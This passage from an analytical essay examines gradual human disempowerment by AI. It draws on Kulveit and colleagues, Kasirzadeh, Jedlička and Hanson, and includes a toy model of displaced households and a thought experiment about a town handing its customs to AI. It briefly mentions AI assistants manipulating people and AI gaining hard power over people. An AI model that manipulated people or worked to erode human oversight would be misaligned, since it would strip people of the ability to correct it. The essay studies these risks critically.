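Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can produce, spread and consume culture, a harmful idea can keep spreading even as it ruins the people who hold it. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI could generate and test new ideas faster than people develop resistance to the bad ones. A transition that is slow overall could therefore include very fast change in what people read and believe.

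States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices, and serve as police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Oil states are the best historical evidence for the argument, but that evidence is mixed. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, though its institutions were already strong and it still needed its people's work.

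Attempts to fix one of these systems can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income, it replaces lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Each loss also makes the next harder to resist. Companies that have replaced their workers have more money for lobbying and face fewer strikes, and politicians who rely on AI for advice on legislation are less able to judge that advice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight, but expect these to be stopgaps because firms and countries would gain by evading them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

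The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is related to the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it ends in a collapse, which theirs does not require. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes her scenario. Smaller harms, including manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, wear down society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The collapse would look sudden to someone who looked only at the last year, but the damage that made it possible would have taken much longer.

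### When a safe pace stops being safe

Slow change gives a society time to respond, but that time is useful only while the society is still able to respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a society could lose that ability. In its scenario, institutions start to see human deliberation as slow and costly, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to contest those decisions, and the delegation becomes irreversible.

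In the model of households that lose their livelihoods, a slow schedule can still leave households waiting if fewer of them can find new livelihoods each year. In the original version, 25 households a year could always find new livelihoods, so spreading 1,000 losses over 50 years left nobody waiting. Suppose instead that 25 households can find new livelihoods in the first year, 24 in the second, and so on down to none in year 26. The 50-year schedule displaces 20 households a year, so nobody has to wait during the first six years. In year 7, only 19 households can find new livelihoods, and one has to wait. By year 25, the backlog is 190 households. After that, no household can find a new livelihood, and the backlog reaches 690 in year 50.

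In general, if *d* households lose their livelihoods each year, and *d* is at most 25, then

last year without a backlog = 26 − *d*,

households that ever find a new livelihood = *d*(51 − *d*)/2.

Displacement itself might instead reduce the number who can move, say by one for every 40 households displaced. The table's last column gives approximate results for that case.

| Years over which the losses are spread | Households displaced per year | Last year without a backlog, if capacity falls every year | Never find a new livelihood, if capacity falls every year | Never find a new livelihood, if capacity falls with displacement |
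|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | none | 675 | 940 |
| 40 | 25 | 1 | 675 | 500 |
| 50 | 20 | 6 | 690 | 400 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 795 | 200 |
| 200 | 5 | 21 | 885 | 100 |

If capacity falls every year regardless of displacement, slower schedules leave more households without a livelihood in the end, because fewer households move in the early years, when moving is easy. Slower schedules also look safe for longer and let households keep their old livelihoods for longer. If capacity instead falls as households are displaced, halving the speed halves the number left without a livelihood on any schedule of 40 years or more.

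Both patterns could occur in an AI transition. The chain in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* fits the second, since people lose skills by handing work over. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and students to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon make worthless. This fits the first pattern, because training stops before AI has replaced anybody. If a government slowed the use of AI but did nothing about such expectations, people could still lose the skills during the delay. In either case, a government that kept capacity from falling below 20 households a year would prevent any backlog on the 50-year schedule.

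A society can also become slower to correct mistakes. Suppose its response time is ten years when a harm begins, and lengthens by *g* years every year. The society then responds after 10/(1 − *g*) years, which is 20 years if *g* is a half. If *g* is 1 or more, it never responds. Shifting baselines could lengthen the response time if each generation grew up thinking it normal to have less say than its parents.

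Not every transfer of decisions leads this far. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people lose every realistic way of regaining their influence. They compare the growth of AI's capabilities with the growth of people's ability to control them. Existing safeguards may still be sufficient even if capabilities grow faster, and there is no agreed way to measure either quantity. In the country without doctors, patients may notice nothing wrong in the year when it becomes impossible to regain that influence.

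### Whether people would resist

Jedlička finds it implausible that society would move towards disaster with almost no resistance, as it does in both scenarios. He objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and none that slows or reverses a trend. Disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI, and many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were.

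He expects two blocs to form, one of people whose living depends on AI and one of people it has pushed aside. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States, and China's government can control how companies deploy AI. These differences make the single "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe less likely.

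Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A prediction of disaster could then alarm people into preventing it. The 2026 proposals to slow the most advanced AI research are some evidence that this can happen, though they have not yet redirected much.

Defenders of the gradual scenarios have several replies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with AI surveillance and automated police could foresee unrest and stop it. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI removes that need. A country that resists alone may end up poorer and weaker than countries that gave way. Jedlička himself grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and that suppressing a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. He also allows that events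 could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

Such a defender might add that resistance may come too late, because people seldom organize before they have a grievance. On the 50-year schedule, nobody is waiting for a livelihood until year 7, when capacity has already fallen by about a quarter. In relative disempowerment, the grievance may come later still, since people are growing richer. The possibility of resistance does make a smooth slide less likely. An unchosen transition could also become partly deliberate if protest forced a public decision while people could still carry one out.

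### Measuring the loss

People would be more likely to act in time if they could see their influence shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of large corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people produce, and the complexity of new laws. They admit that such systems are hard to judge without an outside point of reference. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same difficulty about armed forces, where commanders may not detect small losses of control until they have already ceded authority. It recommends studying the same systems over time, once researchers have formally defined what they are looking for.

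*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people use AI models. It distinguishes disempowerment from deference, since following an AI's advice is not in itself a problem. It suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their work expresses values that people working without AI wouldn't endorse, important work could drift away from human values while people still appeared to be doing it. This is a conjecture about the combined effect of individual habits, and evidence about conversations can't by itself show that an economy or a state has drifted.

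*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal measure for one person who relies on an AI adviser. In simplified form,

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve with the adviser,

and the person's original values determine what counts as an achievement on both sides. The measure captures someone who still wants the same things but has become less able to get them. It leaves for future work the case in which the adviser changes what the person wants. Over a century this omission matters a great deal, because nobody alive at the end will have been an adult at the start, and their values may differ from those of the first generation even if AI had no influence on them.

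### Hanson on values that drift anyway

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people's values will change enormously with or without AI. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he assumes that human cultures are very malleable, that they have changed over the last 100,000 years at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours. If the change is fast enough, they will be alive at the same time as us, more powerful than us and in conflict with us. He concludes that much of the fear of AI is fear of a future that has changed a lot.

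*AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) calls future AIs "literally our descendants". It argues that people now pass on most of what shapes behaviour through culture rather than DNA, and that AIs will inherit laughter, love, law and democracy from the people who build them. It compares opposing such AIs to forbidding people to leave Earth in case their descendants in space outnumber everyone at home.

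Some people argue that AI might change faster than human descendants would. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that human culture would change quickly too, and doubts that clock time matters compared with "the rates of events experienced by key creatures". This argument for relative speed works if everything speeds up together, but it leaves open whose experience should set the measure. If an AI system thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, a decade may seem like a thousand years to the AI but still feel like ten years to the person.

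Hanson's point about overlap also gives a clear instrumental reason to care about speed. If values drift slowly, the people who hold the old ones die before anyone very different comes to power. This spares them a conflict but does nothing to preserve what they valued.

He does worry about the drift itself. Kulveit and colleagues cite his warning that cultures now face less of the selection that once favoured customs good for people, and that this could end in catastrophe. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that changes in values typically come from fights between factions, and that the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be happy with the result. His worry is close to theirs, but he doesn't think AI is needed to cause the drift.

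In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that future people's values would horrify us even after full reflection. He thinks this would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to steer it more, whereas Hanson treats it as a reason to fear AI less. Carlsmith also doubts that training AIs to fit into the human economy will give them human values, or that laws would keep protecting people once AIs held most of the hard power. But he shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling what later generations value.

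How worrying a change in values is depends a lot on its cause. Carlsmith imagines explaining to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and winning him over. If that is possible, Aristotle would have wanted the change on reflection. Hanson denies that reasoning has driven most changes in values, and attributes them to competition, accident, and economic and technological change. A slow unchosen transition is worrying in this respect because it works mainly through competition, which can change values without persuading anyone.

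Others dispute how far people can drift. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases an exchange in which the researcher Katja Grace suggested to Hanson that core values such as happiness have changed little, and that human biology sets limits which AI would not have. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence* records a reply that later generations have rarely had both the power and the wish to exterminate their ancestors. Hanson asks his readers how sure they are that this would stay true if human culture changed much faster. Past generations are weak evidence about that, but better evidence than anyone has about AIs that hold most of the power.

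### Whether the old society would survive

Suppose the slow town hands one custom a year to AI systems, without voting to do so. After a century, the AI systems cook the harvest supper, run the Thursday market and settle the business of the town meeting. All 100 customs continue and the people enjoy them, but nobody in the town could keep any of them going without AI.

Anyone who thinks slow change is enough for continuity must say that the town survived, since it changed no faster than the one that replaced a custom at each New Year's meeting. The constitutive view treats speed as one part of continuity, so its defenders can deny this by adding another condition, such as that people must carry on the customs themselves. The town would fail that condition even though it changed slowly.

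The result of the test of what generations share depends on how we count. If attending a supper is enough to keep the custom, each generation shares all 100 customs with the one before. If people must know how to hold a supper, the first generation passes on 75 of its 100 customs, the second 50 of its 75, the third 25 of its 50, and the fourth none of its 25. On the second count, the chain holds for 75 years and then breaks, although the town changed at the same pace throughout.

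Scheffler's chain of custodians breaks at the same point, because a tradition needs people to preserve it and hand it on. The customs would have lasted longer than ever, but no person would be looking after them.

On Patten's account, the town's culture is lost if AI systems from elsewhere bring up its children. The account is harder to apply to humanity as a whole, because people built the AI systems and trained them on human writing. Patten counts newcomers as members of a culture when existing members have formed them. If AIs could be members in this way, as Hanson's talk of descendants suggests, human civilization would continue even if AIs made all its decisions. A defender of Patten would have to explain why an immigrant's child can inherit a culture and an AI can't. One possible reason is that nobody knows whether AI systems experience or care about anything. Kulveit and colleagues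 recall Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children", a civilization that keeps growing after consciousness has vanished from it.

The instrumental view is about the harm of the transition. Whether the civilization survived is a question for other theories. The townspeople adapted well and live comfortably. But they never consented to the change, and they can no longer correct a mistake without help from the systems that might have made it. They had a hundred years to object, but the slow pace gave them no reason to do so.
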